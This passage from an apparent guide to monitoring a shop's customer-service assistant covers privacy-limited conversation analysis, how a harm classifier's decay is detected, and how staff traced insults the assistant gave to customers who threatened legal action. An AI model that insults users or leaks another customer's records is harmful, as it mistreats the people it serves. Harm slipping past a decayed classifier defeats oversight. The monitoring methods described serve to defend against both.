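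Privacy protections often work by hiding whatever is rare. For general research, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. The shop's application insults 20 customers a month, so a minimum of 50 would remove those conversations even if Clio had put them all in one group.

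Google researchers have a stricter method. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result. If D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ by a single one, a method M satisfies the definition when

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

for every set of possible results E. Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. In CALLIOPE, a model extracts keywords from each conversation, and software adds random noise to the counts and drops every keyword below a threshold. Another step turns the surviving keywords into topics. The threshold removes rare keywords with high probability, as it must, because a word that occurs in one conversation could identify its author. With complete privacy, the model would be guessing the topics without any data.

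Anthropic resolves the conflict by running Clio differently for safety work. It switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check and makes the results traceable to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. The shop could do the same on a smaller scale, with two named reviewers and a record of every conversation they open. For a suspected leak, the software could at first hide the address and show the reviewers only that it doesn't match the account. Strict limits can make bugs harder to trace, as Anthropic's engineers found when they couldn't read the replies they needed.

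Retention periods also limit which failures can be traced. If the shop deletes logs after a month, it can't trace a complaint that arrives in the sixth week after the conversation. It could replace the real names and addresses in confirmed failures with invented ones, keep those records for longer, and delete everything else on schedule. Some conversations may never be available. Anthropic leaves certain organisations out of Clio because their contracts forbid it to retain their data, so it depends on those customers to report failures.

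### Noticing that a detector has decayed

A detector can get worse without any change to its code, for instance when an update gives the assistant a new style of sarcasm that the detector misses. This would be hard to notice from the number of flags. If the shop's detector no longer caught any insults, its flags would fall from about 1,019 a month to 1,000, but the monthly count varies by about 32 by chance.

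Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, make the same point about classifiers that block harmful content. Harm that gets past the classifier is counted as approved traffic and doesn't change the number of blocks. They use two small probes to estimate, from the classifier's internal activations, the chance that each verdict is wrong. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed harm, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. An alarm goes off when likely errors become more common than they were on normal traffic, without anyone having to label the new traffic first.

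To test this, Sandoval and Topcu gradually mixed a new category of harm into the traffic of Llama-Guard-3, a widely available classifier. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no new material. A simpler monitor, which tracked only changes in the classifier's scores, also detected all 100 changes. It was slightly slower, detecting them at 13.4% of traffic, but gave no false alarms in the same 90 runs, so a team that wants to avoid false alarms might reasonably prefer it.

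After an alarm, people label a batch of recent items, and the system retrains its probes on them. This restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels. When several new categories arrived one after another, two of five sequences ended with a change that set off no alarm. By then the monitor's baseline for normal traffic already included the earlier harmful material.

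The changes were simulated, the texts were single exchanges in English, and the probes need access to the classifier's internals. The more important limitation for the shop is that even if insults became ten times as common, they would make up only 0.02% of replies, far below the level at which these alarms went off. Such a monitor could alert the shop to a large change in its traffic, but not to its detector starting to miss a few insults.

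A cheaper check, better suited to the shop, is for staff to run the 59 insults from their targeted tests through the detector every week. With a recall of 95%, it should miss about three. If recall fell to 80%, it would miss about 12. Staff should keep adding newly confirmed insults, because an old set can't show whether the detector recognises new kinds. Pinterest similarly rechecks its judge against expert labels. It also sends a random part of each day's sample for human review and keeps the same version of the underlying model where the supplier allows it.

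### Following up one insult

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant told her to have an adult read her the instructions. The staff open the conversation and confirm that it did, but the detector had not flagged the reply.

They first limit the damage. They don't yet know what triggered the insult, so they pass every angry customer in a long conversation to an employee, about 67 replies a day. They apologise to the customer and save the full record, including the assistant's version, the help pages and the tool results, before the shop's schedule deletes it. (For a leak they would switch off the order lookup instead, and the 72 hours for notifying the authorities would already be running.)

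Next they search for similar cases. They find no others with the exact words, so they spend 33 hours reading the past month's 2,000 replies to angry customers in long conversations. They find 20 insults, including the one they started with. The detector had flagged the other 19, but nobody had read that month's flags. All 20 customers had mentioned a lawyer, so the staff can now reduce the transfers to about seven a day.

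To find the cause, the staff rerun the 20 conversations, changing one thing at a time. They have to regenerate all of the assistant's replies, not just the last, because the earlier ones in the log are already curt. Suppose the cause is an instruction to keep replies short. With the instruction, 1 in 10 replies to a legal threat is an insult, and without it, none in 300 are. The staff remove the instruction, save a shortened conversation as a regression test, and add the missed insult to the detector's weekly set.

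The staff don't yet know whether the repair works for real customers. While every legal threat is transferred to an employee, the assistant can't insult those customers, even if the repair failed. The staff should therefore return these conversations to the assistant gradually, with a check on each reply before it goes out, and count any insults the check stops.

### How many clean replies show an improvement?

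The rule of three also gives the number of clean replies that the shop needs for each claim:

| Claim, at the 95% limit | Clean replies in all traffic | Or clean replies to legal threats | Time in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults are rarer than 20 per million | 150,000 | 30 | 4.5 days |
| Less than half as common | 300,000 | 60 | 9 days |
| Less than a tenth as common | 1,500,000 | 300 | 6.5 weeks |

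If the staff count only replies to legal threats, they avoid almost all the reading but wait just as long, because the assistant writes only about 200 such replies a month. This count would also miss any insults the repair has caused in other replies, so the staff should keep reading the detector's flags from all traffic. The detector misses 5% of insults, so relying on it raises the figures for all traffic by about 5%.

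The old rate is also uncertain, because 20 insults in a million replies is consistent with a true rate of 12 to 31 per million. To be safe, the shop could aim to rule out a rate of 12 per million, which takes about 250,000 replies with no insults.

If one insult turns up, the staff need about 237,000 replies instead of 150,000 to support the first claim. They should choose the number of replies before they start counting, because a team that restarts the count after every insult will eventually get a long enough clean run by luck, even if nobody has repaired the assistant.

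For leaks, supporting the first claim takes 1.5 million clean replies, and showing a tenfold reduction takes 15 million, or 15 months of traffic. The shop will have changed its assistant several times by then, so its best evidence that a leak is fixed is a test that reproduces the faulty lookup and shows the software rejecting the wrong customer's record.
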